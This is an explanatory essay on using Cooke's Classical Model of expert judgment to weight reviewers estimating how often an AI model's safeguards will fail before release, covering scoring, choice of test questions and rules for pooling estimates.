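As with the commuter's bus rides, the three values mark off four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The true answer to this question was above 72, which C had given only a 5% chance. One answer in an outer range means little, because a reviewer with sound probabilities should have one about every ten questions. The facilitator asks ten questions and counts how many true answers fell in each range.

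| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for a sound reviewer | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

### The calibration score

The last column measures how far each reviewer's counts are from the expected ones. For each range, let s be the share of true answers that fell in it and p the share expected there. The facilitator calculates

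test statistic = 2 × N × (sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s / p))

where N is the number of test questions and ln is the natural logarithm. A range that caught no answers adds nothing. For A, the statistic is 2 × 10 × (0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45)), or 2.1. For B it is 0.9 and for C it is 15.0. A perfect match between observed and expected shares would give zero.

If a reviewer's probabilities are sound and the questions are unrelated, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for counts sorted into four groups. The facilitator reads the calibration score from that curve:

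calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ test statistic)

The calibration score is the chance that a reviewer with sound probabilities would, through bad luck, get counts at least this far from the expected ones. Cooke's later papers call it "statistical accuracy". Colson and Cooke (2017) write in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the word "calibration" misled engineers into thinking that somebody was adjusting the experts' answers, as they would adjust an instrument.

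A had no surprises in ten questions and still scored lower than B, because that suggests A's ranges are slightly too wide. This is weak evidence, since a perfectly calibrated reviewer has a 35% chance of having no surprises in ten questions. Such a reviewer would also produce A's exact counts in about 8.6% of sets of ten questions, and B's in only 2.6%. The gap between 0.55 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) point out in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that even a perfectly calibrated expert has an expected score of only 0.5.

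Luck is a poor explanation for C's score. Six of the ten true answers fell outside the ranges that C expected to contain 90% of them. A well-calibrated reviewer would have six or more misses in about one of every 7,000 sets of ten questions.

Ten questions are enough to identify a reviewer like C, but not to separate good reviewers from slightly better ones. A common rule of thumb for this kind of test requires at least five expected answers in every range, and with ten questions the outer ranges have only half an expected answer each. Cooke (2022) accepts this limitation in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* and uses ten questions by default, as a compromise that shows large differences between experts without tiring them.

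A severely overconfident expert can still score well by chance, especially when there are few questions. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. On ten questions, this expert has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 and a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague. On five questions, the chances are 36% and 24%.

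The score also depends on the number of questions. If C had answered twenty and the counts had been 6, 4, 4 and 6, the proportions would be the same but the score would drop from 0.002 to about 0.0000014, because chance is less likely to produce such poor proportions over more questions. To compare reviewers who answered different numbers of questions, the facilitator uses the smallest number as N for all of them.

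### The information score

A reviewer could be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, such as estimating that a bus ride will take between one minute and six hours. The information score measures how concentrated a reviewer's estimates are compared with a uniform distribution over a range of plausible answers.

To set that range for the question about the older model, the facilitator finds the lowest and highest of all the reviewers' values and the true answer, here 10 and 110. The usual practice is to extend this interval by a tenth of its length at each end, which gives 0 to 120. The facilitator assumes that a reviewer's probability is spread evenly within each of the four ranges. If r is the share of the whole interval that one range covers, then

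information score for one question = sum over the four ranges of p × ln(p / r)

A's ranges cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the interval, so A's score is 2 × (0.05 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.2)), or about 0.55. C's ranges cover 50%, 5%, 5% and 40%, which gives 1.76. B, who was unusually unsure about this question, gets 0.10. An estimate that spread probability evenly over the interval would score zero. Over all ten questions, the averages are 0.6 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.8 for C.

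C got the highest information score on a question C got wrong. This can happen because the true value affects the score only if it lies outside the range of everyone's values and so stretches the interval. Information scores from different panels aren't comparable, because the interval depends on what the other reviewers said. For quantities that might be ten or a thousand times larger than expected, the facilitator does the same calculation on a logarithmic scale.

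### Why C loses nearly all influence

Each reviewer's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below the cut-off

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight, no cut-off | Weight, cut-off at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.715 |
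| C | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 |

C is the most precise of the three but gets only 0.3% of the weight. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several powers of ten, so calibration almost entirely determines the weights. B's calibration score is about 460 times C's. Halving the width of all C's ranges would add roughly 0.6 to C's information score, so C would need to halve them more than 700 times to match B's weight.

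Cooke intended calibration to outweigh information, because anyone can get a high information score by writing down three numbers close together, and precision should not make up for being wrong. Information still matters among reviewers who are about equally well calibrated. B's weight is 2.5 times A's, and more of that advantage comes from B's narrower ranges than from better calibration.

For a release decision this priority seems right. C gives a 1% chance that more than 5% of the sealed requests will succeed, and that figure depends on the upper end of C's estimates. On the test questions, the truth was above C's 95% value three times in ten, when C had allowed for one time in twenty. That record makes C's 1% unreliable, however much C knows about filters.

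But the calibration score is very sensitive to single answers. If just one of C's six surprises had landed in the neighbouring inner range, C's score would have risen from 0.0018 to 0.014. If one surprise at each end had done so, the score would have been 0.10 and C would have had 14% of the weight. The same happens in real studies. In a European study with eight experts and 23 test questions, Cooke removed one question at a time and recalculated the weights. The leading expert had 77% of the weight with all 23 questions, and between 40% and 100% with one removed.

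### The cut-off and the virtual reviewer

The weights turn the reviewers' estimates into one through a linear pool, which is a weighted average of their probability distributions:

pool = (sum of each reviewer's weight × distribution) / (sum of the weights)

On the question about the older model, the pool of A and B has 5%, 50% and 95% values of about 11, 51 and 108, so the true answer of 75 falls in its third range. The facilitator can do this for all ten questions, count the true answers in each range, and give the pool a calibration score and an information score as if it were another reviewer. Cooke calls this virtual reviewer the "decision maker", although it makes no decisions.

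The facilitator can choose the cut-off by trying every possible value, scoring the pool each one produces, and keeping the value whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke notes that this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The alternatives are a fixed cut-off, usually 0.05 or 0.01, and one so low that every expert gets some weight.

In the invented case, the optimised cut-off would leave only B. No set of counts on ten questions gives a higher calibration score than B's. A pool's information score can't exceed the weighted average of its members' scores, which is about 0.89 here, so any pool that includes A would score at most 0.74 for calibration times information, against B's 0.83. The estimate would come entirely from B, a forecaster with no background in AI who beat A partly by luck. The facilitator has instead announced a fixed cut-off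 of 0.05 before the panel starts, which keeps A and B and excludes C.

Although C has zero weight, C's written reasons stay in the report, and C's values still help to set the interval for the information scores. Cooke explains that when optimisation excludes experts who scored well, the remaining experts already capture what the excluded ones could contribute. This explanation doesn't apply to C, who scored badly.

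In another version of the model, the weights change from question to question. It uses each reviewer's information score on that question alone, so reviewers who know little about a subject can lower their own influence by giving a wide range. On the question about the older model, B's weight would fall from 0.715 to about 0.21 and A's would rise to 0.79. This works only if reviewers recognize when they know little. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the paper by Cooke and colleagues, cites anecdotal evidence that training improves this ability. The invented panel has had little training, so its facilitator uses the same weights for every question.

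### How real experts score

C's result is ordinary. Colson and Cooke report that of 320 experts in 33 studies between 2006 and early 2015, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, and half of all the experts scored below 0.005. If all of them had been well calibrated, only about one in twenty would have scored below 0.05. These were paid professional studies of subjects such as volcanoes, invasive carp and mistakes by air traffic controllers, with 4 to 21 experts each.

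The newer totals are slightly worse. By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies with 530 experts. The appendix to Cooke and colleagues' paper shows that 140 of them passed at the 5% level, so 390 (74%) failed. In 2022 Cooke extended the collection to 58 studies and 615 experts, but he reported scores for combinations of experts and gave no new count of individuals who scored below 0.05.

Calibration scores also differ enormously among experts on the same panel. Colson and Cooke found that in the 33 earlier studies, the best expert's score was typically 890,000 times the worst one's (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few extreme panels). In seven of those studies, even the best expert scored below the 0.05 cut-off. If reviewers of AI safeguards are like these experts, a panel of ten would usually have two or three members above the cut-off, and some panels would have none.

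Differences this large could still be partly luck. Some experts may have been tired, or the questions may have happened to suit others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the experts' answers to each question among the panel members, 1,000 times per study. If luck alone explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score would be above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, but it was above that level in 20. They estimate that luck alone may account for the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

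This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at the kind of question in the test. But the shuffling is done within one study, so it cannot show that someone who is good at estimating how often filters fail will also be good at estimating how many people will attack them.

The failure rate itself calls for some caution, because the calibration score assumes that the test questions are unrelated. If they share a cause, one unexpected event can push many answers into the same range and make a well-calibrated expert score very poorly. Calleo (2026) simulated this problem in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, and in the worst setting 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05. In three real studies about politics, conflict and economics, Calleo estimated that sets of 18 to 21 questions contained only as much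 information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

Overlap between questions is probably not the main reason that three-quarters of experts fail, because 68% was the extreme case and the estimated overlap in the real studies was much smaller. But overlap could matter a lot for a panel on AI safeguards. Ten questions about the same company's filters might all have surprising answers because of one new jailbreak. Calleo's corrections lower the effective number of questions, which raises every expert's calibration score and reduces the gaps between the scores.

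### What a sponsor agrees to in advance

Because weights this unequal will upset someone, Cooke wanted everyone involved to accept the procedure before seeing the result. His 1991 book sets four conditions for what he calls rational consensus. The data and calculations must be open to scrutiny, so that a competent outsider could reproduce the result. The estimates must face an empirical test, which the test questions provide. The procedure must be neutral, meaning that it encourages reviewers to state what they really believe. It must also be fair, meaning that the organisers don't judge any reviewer better or worse before the scores are in.

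A company's release committee that accepts these conditions can't give extra weight to a famous reviewer or to one whose estimate it likes. It must let outsiders check the scores, but it need not publish which reviewer gave which estimate. Organisers of such studies usually publish the experts' names and reasoning, and let only the sponsor's own reviewers see who gave each estimate. The committee must also make the technical choices beforehand, including the test questions, the cut-off and whether to use a logarithmic scale. Cooke warns that the choice of scale can affect the result, whereas the amount by which the facilitator extends the interval rarely does.

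The procedure is fair even though it gives C no weight, because C started level with the others and lost influence through ten answers that anyone can check. Averaging the estimates equally would ignore evidence about how reliable each one is, and choosing weights by reputation would be guessing.

The agreement matters most when the result is unwelcome. C was the only reviewer whose estimate was inside the committee's 10% limit, so excluding C pushes the panel towards holding the model back. Without the agreement, the committee could decide that some of the test questions had been unfair. Deleting two of C's six surprises, one from each end, would raise C's score from 0.0018 to 0.04, and deleting a third would raise it to 0.14, well above the cut-off. Deleting questions because the result was unwelcome would be the same kind of mistake as Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey, where only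 the people who gave alarming answers had to explain themselves.

A sponsor can still back out afterwards, but it should have to say which of the four conditions the panel broke. By signing up, the committee accepts the panel's estimate of the risk, which it compares with a limit it chose itself. Signing up does not oblige the committee to release or withhold the model.

### Does the score reward honest answers?

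Critics have questioned whether the method meets Cooke's own condition of neutrality. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating exactly what they believe. Several rules are strictly proper for each question separately. The calibration score is not, because it is defined only for a whole set of answers. Calleo lists this among the standing criticisms of the model.

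Cooke replies that scoring questions one at a time rewards the wrong thing. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses, every toss earns the same score whether it lands heads or tails. The total is therefore the same after 100 heads as after 50, even though 100 heads would show that the forecaster was badly wrong about the coin.

In his other example, two weather forecasters each make 1,000 predictions, giving a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the predicted share of days in every group. For the second, it never rains on the days below 50% and always rains on the days above. Only the first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule, gives the second a better score, 0.835 against 0.665.

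The rain example is less damaging than Cooke suggests. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% would be wrong on 250 days with the first forecaster and never with the second, so the second deserves the higher score for that purpose. A release committee, however, compares a stated probability with a limit of 10% and has to take the number at face value. If events that a reviewer rated at 15% never happened, the committee would hold back a safe model. For a limit like this one, Cooke is right to put calibration first.

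Cooke also has a mathematical defence, which he sets out in full in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016). The product of calibration and information, with a cut-off, is strictly proper in the long run. As the number of questions grows, a reviewer whose stated probabilities differ from their real beliefs expects their calibration score to fall almost certainly below the cut-off, giving them a weight of zero, while an honest reviewer expects a positive weight. The proof needs the cut-off, so Cooke includes one even though C's weight is tiny without it.

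The proof works for any measure of concentration that stays within fixed limits, so it doesn't require the information score. Cooke chose that score for practical reasons, because it gives the same result in metres and in kilometres and changes slowly enough for calibration to dominate. He compares designing such a method to designing a bicycle, which has to obey Newton's laws but can't be deduced from them.

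Ten questions are not a long run, however, and the proof also assumes that reviewers see every question as an independent draw with the same four probabilities. A reviewer who set out to cheat would not. Suppose this reviewer knows almost nothing but can always name one number that is certainly too low and another that is certainly too high. The cheat gives three values that are all far too high on one question and all far too low on another. On four questions, the lowest value is too low and the other two are too high. On the last four, the lower two are too low and the highest is too high. The counts are then 1, 4, 4 and 1, the same as B's, so the cheat gets the top calibration score without giving any honest estimates.

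No scoring formula for whole sets of 5/50/95 estimates can fully prevent this, but it is easy to spot. The facilitator in the invented case asks for a written reason with every estimate and checks for absurd values before scoring anything. The facilitator also keeps all the true answers secret until the reviewers have finished, because a reviewer who had seen eight answers could work out which ranges the last two ought to fall in.

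## Finding test questions for AI safeguards

Reviewer C lost all influence because of ten answers, so it matters whether those ten were good test questions. A facilitator who wants to score reviewers of AI safeguards has few precedents to copy and must find the questions almost from scratch. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 expert panels on subjects from volcanoes and dams to share options, and none of them dealt with AI. The nearest was a panel on information security, in which 13 experts answered ten test questions.

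### What a test question needs

A test question should come from the reviewers' own field and have an answer that the facilitator knows or will soon know. Reviewers must not be able to look it up. The question should also resemble the one the panel was set up to answer, which here is the share of the 400 sealed requests that outside testers will get the model to answer.

Resemblance is the hardest of these to judge. Cooke and Goossens suggest asking whether an expert who was badly overconfident on the test questions should have as much influence on the final estimate as one who did well. A committee that says yes doesn't trust the questions and shouldn't use them to weight the experts. It has to answer before it sees any scores.

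Test questions cannot perfectly match the real ones, because a facilitator who could measure the real quantity would not need a panel. A Dutch study of flood defences came close. Its organisers wanted to know how far predicted water levels would differ from measured ones when the water stood more than 3.5 metres above a baseline, so they tested the experts on the same comparison at about 2 metres. For AI safeguards, the equivalent is a question about the measured results of an attack on an earlier model or another company's model.

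A question can also be too obscure. A panel on space debris had to say how many tracked pieces entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts did not know the figures and assumed that the number kept growing, but it went up and down almost at random. Cooke and Goossens count this as a failed choice of test question because the experts had no relevant knowledge. Asking how many jailbreak reports a company received in one particular week would probably fail in the same way.

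The usual evidence against general-knowledge questions, such as the length of a river or the population of a country, is a 1988 study by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, although using such questions would save a lot of trouble. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) describes what appears to be the same experiment, which compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers did significantly better on technical questions, in both calibration and information, but there was no significant difference on general knowledge. A facilitator who used only general-knowledge questions would therefore have had no reason to prefer the teachers on technical matters.

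The experiment compared two groups at one institution, so it can't show that an individual's general-knowledge score is worthless. In the invented panel, general-knowledge questions might show that B, the forecaster, handles probabilities well, but they wouldn't test what A knows about jailbreaks.

Bolger and Rowe, two critics of the classical model, go further. They argue that even questions from the right field mainly measure skill at describing probabilities, as Rae and Alexander (2017) summarise in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*. Someone who knows little but is well calibrated can outscore a knowledgeable colleague who is overconfident. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that nobody has given a reason why calibration should not carry over to the real questions. This reply seems good enough to justify scoring for a release limit, which depends on the upper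 end of each reviewer's estimates. But it puts the burden of proof on the critics without showing that calibration does carry over, and evidence that would settle the matter is scarce because the real answers so rarely become known.

Rae and Alexander also report that experts lose their advantage over lay people when nobody knows the answer until after the estimate. They attribute this to experts having too few comparable past cases and too little feedback to learn from. A jailbreak specialist might do well on past attack exercises because they half-remember similar results, but do no better than anyone else on the 90-day question. Some test questions should therefore ask about results that do not exist yet.

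### Five sources of questions

| Source | Who holds the answer | How it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished attack exercises on earlier models | The developer and the testers it hired | Testers talk, or a reviewer took part |
| Share of a sealed set of harmful messages that a filter missed | The laboratory that wrote the set | The developer prints the figure in a safety report |
| Time from a past release to the first reported bypass | The company's security team and whoever found the bypass | The finder posts it online with a date |
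| Number of misuse incidents after a past release | The company's misuse investigators | Press reports or filings to regulators |
| Result of a trial that is still running | Nobody until the trial ends | Staff share interim results |

Test questions based on attack exercises are closest to the question in dispute, because the attackers change their methods as they try to get past safeguards. But the developer usually decides which results to share. If it shares only the exercises in which its safeguards held, every true answer will be low, and a pessimistic reviewer will look less accurate than they are. The facilitator should ask for a list of all exercises in a given period and choose from it at random.

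Questions about miss rates are easier to produce in quantity. A facilitator who runs short of questions can pay a laboratory to write 1,000 new messages and run an existing filter on them. The result depends on how strictly the company has set the filter, so the question has to specify the setting. Attackers also learn from their failures, which a test with a fixed set of messages doesn't capture, so a reviewer who estimates miss rates accurately may still underestimate what determined people achieve in three months.

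The time until a first bypass reflects attackers' persistence, but bypasses only become known through reports, and criminals have no reason to report what they find. It is also awkward to score. Suppose that a reviewer's 50% and 95% values are 40 and 90 days, and that nobody has reported a bypass by day 60, when the facilitator has to close the question. The true answer could fall in the range from 40 to 90 days or in the range above 90. Asking how many of a dozen past releases had a reported bypass within a week avoids this scoring problem.

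Incident counts are the weakest of the five because they depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. Anthropic ran contractor platforms without its biological-weapons filters for about a year, and a count of known gaps taken in the middle of that year would have missed this one. A usable question would be how many confirmed incidents are in the company's log on a stated date, since that at least has one answer.

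An unfinished trial can supply test questions whose answers nobody can look up. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts for Active Site's laboratory trial with novices before the results came in. However, a trial can overrun, and a reviewer may be able to change its result. Reviewer A, for instance, should stay out of any jailbreak contest whose outcome is a test question.

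Published results can still be used to train reviewers. Cooke and Goossens describe a typical study as starting with a trial run on one expert to fix the wording, followed by a group session in which everyone practises on about five test questions and sees how the scoring works. A reviewer who remembers the published answer to a practice question gains no advantage. Active Site's two completion rates and public benchmark scores would suit a practice session.

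### Three questions in full

These three questions belong to the invented case. The panel meets in March 2027 and the facilitator scores the answers at the end of April. The question about the older model, whose true answer was 75, reads in full:

> Between 8 and 19 June 2026, an outside laboratory sent the developer's previous model 500 requests that its rules prohibited. Using an ordinary customer account, the laboratory tried the same 20 jailbreaks, all public by 1 June, on each request. How many of the 500 requests did the model answer at least once? An answer counts if at least two of three graders from outside the company agreed that it gave real help.

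Another question concerns a different company's filter:

> On 1 February 2027, a university group ran 1,000 newly written messages through the input filter of another company's model, at the setting its paying customers had that day. Every message asked for help with fraud, half in English and half in Spanish, and none used a jailbreak. How many of the 1,000 did the filter let through?

The answer to the next one does not exist when the reviewers make their estimates:

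> A third company will open a public contest to break the safeguards of its current model on 1 April 2027. How many separate jailbreaks will the judges have confirmed by noon UTC on 21 April? Two entries count as one if the judges rule that a single repair would stop both. The company may repair its safeguards during the contest. The question is void if the contest starts after 5 April.

The questions use different units partly to limit anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has just thought about. In Rae and Alexander's example, someone who estimates the death rate for driving and then for riding a motorbike tends to put the two closer together than they are. Ten questions that were all about jailbreak rates would make the same mistake more likely.

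Ten questions is also about as many as reviewers can answer well in one sitting if they give written reasons. Cooke and Goossens found that experts begin to tire after two hours, and they advise against sessions longer than half a day.

### When one surprise spoils many answers

Test questions whose answers share a cause can ruin a small panel's scores. Suppose, in another version of the invented case, that four questions concern attacks in the same spring, and that someone then publishes a powerful jailbreak that neither A nor B foresaw. For both A and B, three true answers that would have fallen between their 50% and 95% values now fall above their 95% values. B's counts change from 1, 4, 4 and 1 to 1, 4, 1 and 4, and B's calibration score falls from 0.83 to 0.003. A's score falls from 0.55 to 0.036. C was already below the cut-off, so this one event would leave nobody on the panel above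 it.

Calleo measured how often this happens to perfectly calibrated experts. The simulations placed questions at random points on a map and correlated the answers to nearby questions. With unrelated questions, about 3% of calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on ten questions. At the two strongest correlations, 10% and 14% did. The 68% from the same study is for 100 questions at the strongest correlation, which held about as much information as 13 unrelated questions. Adding questions made the problem worse because the formula counts each one as independent evidence.

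A panel with ten questions is therefore much less exposed than the 68% suggests, but it also has little information to lose. If the surprises on any two questions have a correlation of 0.25, then by Calleo's formula ten questions provide as much information as about six unrelated ones, and no number of questions provides more than about 15 unrelated ones would.

Calleo's three real studies show how easily an organiser can write linked questions. In the one on political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. Depending on how Calleo described the links, the 21 questions were equivalent to between 8 and 15 unrelated ones. Before Calleo corrected for the links, all 15 experts scored below 0.001. Afterwards, one came close to 0.05 and the others were still far below it, so the links explained only part of the poor scores.

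Many questions about AI are linked in this way. OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists years before most forecasters expected, and that alone could have produced surprises on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, help for novices and the success of biological jailbreaks. An unexpected jump in capability can also affect filters at several companies at once, because attackers can use the new model to write better jailbreaks against all of them.

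Calleo's results suggest that linked questions penalize generalists more than specialists. Specialists anticipate part of a common shock, so their errors on different questions are less correlated. In simulated panels with the strongest link, about a quarter of the calibrated generalists scored below 0.05. In the invented case, this would count against B, whose knowledge of AI comes only from the evidence file.

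The scores can't show whether a set of misses came from a shared surprise or from a bias the reviewers already had. A European and American study of how fast radioactive particles settle on surfaces, one of the 45 that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, had 14 test questions. All but one of the true values were above the median of the experts' pooled estimates. The equal-weight pool got a calibration score of 0.001, while the best expert got 0.52. The measurements may have run high for some common reason, or most of the experts may have had the wrong idea. Calleo notes that only outside information, such as a history of similar measurements, can show which explanation is right.

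The best protection against linked questions is to choose a varied set before anyone answers them. The facilitator can record each question's company, kind of safeguard, type of attacker, subject and period, and allow no more than two questions about the same company in the same period. Calleo recommends recording attributes like these so that an analyst can later estimate how the questions are linked.

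Correcting the scores is less satisfactory. The simplest correction multiplies the test statistic by the ratio of the effective number of questions to the actual number, and existing software has a setting for it. With a correlation of 0.25, reviewer C's score rises from 0.002 to 0.036, still below the cut-off. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to 0.052, and C rejoins the panel with about 6% of the weight. A committee that wanted to include C could therefore argue for a slightly higher correlation, and ten answers are too few to prove that estimate wrong.

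The correction also makes poor reviewers harder to catch. In one of Calleo's simulated panels, half the experts were badly calibrated. The uncorrected score put 76% of them below 0.05, while the corrected score put only 56% there. The corrected weights also did slightly worse than the uncorrected ones when Calleo tried them on new questions. A release panel could sensibly set the weights with the uncorrected scores and publish the corrected scores beside them, choosing the correction method before the reviewers begin.

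### How long a score stays valid

Cooke and Goossens leave open whether experts stay well calibrated over time. The question is pressing for safeguards because the models, the filters and the attackers' methods can all change between panels.

Evidence from other fields suggests that a forecaster's score depends partly on the kind of question. In their 1999 guide, Cooke and Goossens describe Dutch weather forecasters who predicted rain, visibility and wind for five successive six-hour periods over six years. The forecasters were much better calibrated for the first 12 hours than for later periods. So a reviewer who predicts the results of two-week attack exercises well has not shown the same skill over 90 days. The guide also mentions a study of Dutch project managers in which younger managers judged the chances of project proposals better than older ones, but the younger managers also had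 more of their projects in the Netherlands, where outcomes were easier to predict.

Knowledge of particular attacks probably goes out of date fastest. A's sense of which jailbreaks work could be half useless after a year in which developers have changed how they train refusals. C's habit of giving ranges that are far too narrow seems likelier to last, since it showed up on several kinds of questions. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly either changes for AI safeguards, so a facilitator would have no basis for claiming that scores last exactly a year.

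A cautious rule would let a score expire after six months or when the developer releases a new generation of model, whichever comes first. The facilitator can then replace the oldest questions and rescore everyone on the ones that remain. But a single question can change a calibration score a lot, so weights based on a changing set of ten questions will fluctuate from one panel to the next. If reviewers who ranked high in spring regularly rank low in autumn, the scores don't measure anything lasting, and the facilitator should stop using them for weights.

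Each panel can supply a test question for the next. Ninety days after a release, the facilitator can score A, B and C on the 400 sealed requests. If the developer holds a model back, there is no outcome to score, so over several years the record would come mostly from models that panels had judged fairly safe. It would include few cases in which an optimistic reviewer would have been badly wrong, which would make optimists look better than they are.

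### When there are too few questions

A developer's first panel may find only four or five questions that meet the standard. Filling the gap with general-knowledge questions or questions about spam filters would be a mistake. Questions about spam would favour C, who spent ten years working on spam filters, and the committee would learn little about A from the answers.

Several developers could instead contribute unpublished results to an outside body's question bank. Each panel could then draw on results from companies other than the one under review. This would also spread the questions across companies, which is needed to protect against shared surprises. The developers would have to trust the outside body with figures that could embarrass them, and that body would have to retire each question once a reviewer had seen its answer.

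More test questions can also be bought, since a laboratory can run a fresh test on an old model within weeks. Cooke and Goossens estimate that a full expert study takes one to three months of one person's work, including finding test questions. That costs little compared with training a large AI model, so a big developer can hardly object to the expense.

Having many test questions does not guarantee usable scores. A panel on how radioactive material moves through soil had four experts and 31 test questions, which a British radiation-protection agency had helped to choose. All the experts did badly, and so did every way of combining their answers. The analysts reviewed the questions and answers, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the poor results to the small number of experts and bad luck.

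If organisers cannot find good test questions, Cooke and Goossens advise them to stop claiming that the weights rest on tested performance and to choose a more modest goal. One is a census, which describes the range of views among people who know the subject. Another is what they call political consensus, in which each interested group gets the same number of seats and the same weight. A census suits a dispute over safeguards better, because equal seats for the developer and its critics would turn the estimate into a negotiation. The facilitator would give every reviewer equal weight and tell the committee that nobody had tested them.

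## Combining the estimates, and when not to

The hypothetical panel has finished its two rounds of estimates and its ten test questions. Reviewer A puts the chance that more than 5% of the sealed requests will succeed at 30%, B at 12% and C at 1%. The release committee wants one figure to compare with its 10% limit, and that figure could be anywhere from 6% to 17%, depending on the rule the facilitator uses to combine the estimates.

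### Five rules and the same three reviewers

The equal-weight linear pool is the ordinary average, (30 + 12 + 1) / 3, or 14.3%. The performance-weighted pool uses the weights that the reviewers earned on the test questions: 0.285 for A, 0.715 for B and 0 for C. This gives 0.285 × 30 + 0.715 × 12, or 17.1%. The median, the middle answer, is B's 12%.

Averaging log odds takes more steps. Odds divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't, so A's 30% becomes 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.429. B's odds are 0.136 and C's are 0.0101. The facilitator takes the logarithms of the odds, averages them and converts the result back. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

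pooled odds = (0.429 × 0.136 × 0.0101)^(1/3) ≈ 0.084

Odds of 0.084 correspond to a probability of 7.7%.

The last rule averages quantiles, such as the three values in a 5/50/95 estimate. Each quantile is a value that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. The facilitator averages the reviewers' 5% values, 50% values and 95% values separately, and gets 0.5%, 1.6% and 5.1%. If the probability between 1.6% and 5.1% is spread evenly, the chance that the share is above 5% is about 6%.

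Three of these rules lead to holding the model back, and two lead to releasing it. They differ mainly in how they treat a reviewer whose answer is far from the others, and changing one answer at a time shows this most clearly.

| Rule | Actual answers | If C had said 0.01% | If A had said 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight linear pool | 14.3% | 14.0% | 34.3% |
| Performance weights | 17.1% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
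| Median | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Average of log odds | 7.7% | 1.8% | 18.8% |

A linear pool responds much more to high estimates of the probability of failure than to low ones. If C's estimate fell a hundredfold, the average would barely change, but a higher estimate from A could more than double it. On an equally weighted panel of ten, one reviewer who was certain of failure would keep the pooled probability at 10% or more and could block release alone.

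Averaging the log odds lets one reviewer who says 0% force the pooled answer to zero. There is still a reasonable argument for this method. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities, gives about one in twenty, and it would give about the same if the second reviewer had said one in a thousand. It therefore discards most of the information in the second reviewer's estimate. Averaging the log odds gives about one in 3,000, which may be the better summary if both reviewers are well calibrated and have seen the same evidence.

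But C did badly on the test questions, and the 7.7% is below the limit only because C is included. Averaging the log odds of A and B alone, with their performance weights, gives 16%. So in this panel, how much influence C has matters more than the choice between the two kinds of average.

The median protects against one eccentric answer, but it reflects only the middle of the panel's estimates. On a panel of three, it is one person's estimate. On a panel split into two camps, it is unstable because one reviewer changing sides can move it from one camp's figure to the other's.

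Averaging experts' quantiles can produce a range that overlaps with none of theirs. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original range. A linear pool would give a range of about 0 to 11. People probably average quantiles without realising there is an alternative because it is easy to do in a spreadsheet and looks harmless.

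Real data show the same overconfidence. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, a calibration test would reject the quantile average at the 5% level, and in nine it would do so even at the much stricter 0.1% level. A linear pool of well-calibrated experts tends to be too wide, so some statisticians have recommended averaging quantiles instead. But most experts in these collections are poorly calibrated, and a somewhat wide pool partly makes up for their overly narrow ranges.

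Even someone who wants only a single best guess should combine the experts' distributions first, then take the median. In an American study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200. Over 570 such predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians typically gave an error 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool's median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's. Most of the gain came from pooling whole distributions, and the weights added roughly another 13%.

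### Choosing the rule before the estimates arrive

The choice of rule can decide the result without anyone being dishonest. A committee that hoped to release the model could find the argument for log odds persuasive and adopt that rule after seeing the 7.7%. A committee that wanted to delay could do the same with performance weights.

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which set out standard methods for health agencies, found a lack of empirical evidence for the recommendations behind almost every choice of method. Where evidence doesn't settle which rule to use for combining estimates, the only way to keep people from choosing one for the answer it gives is to have them choose before the answer is known.

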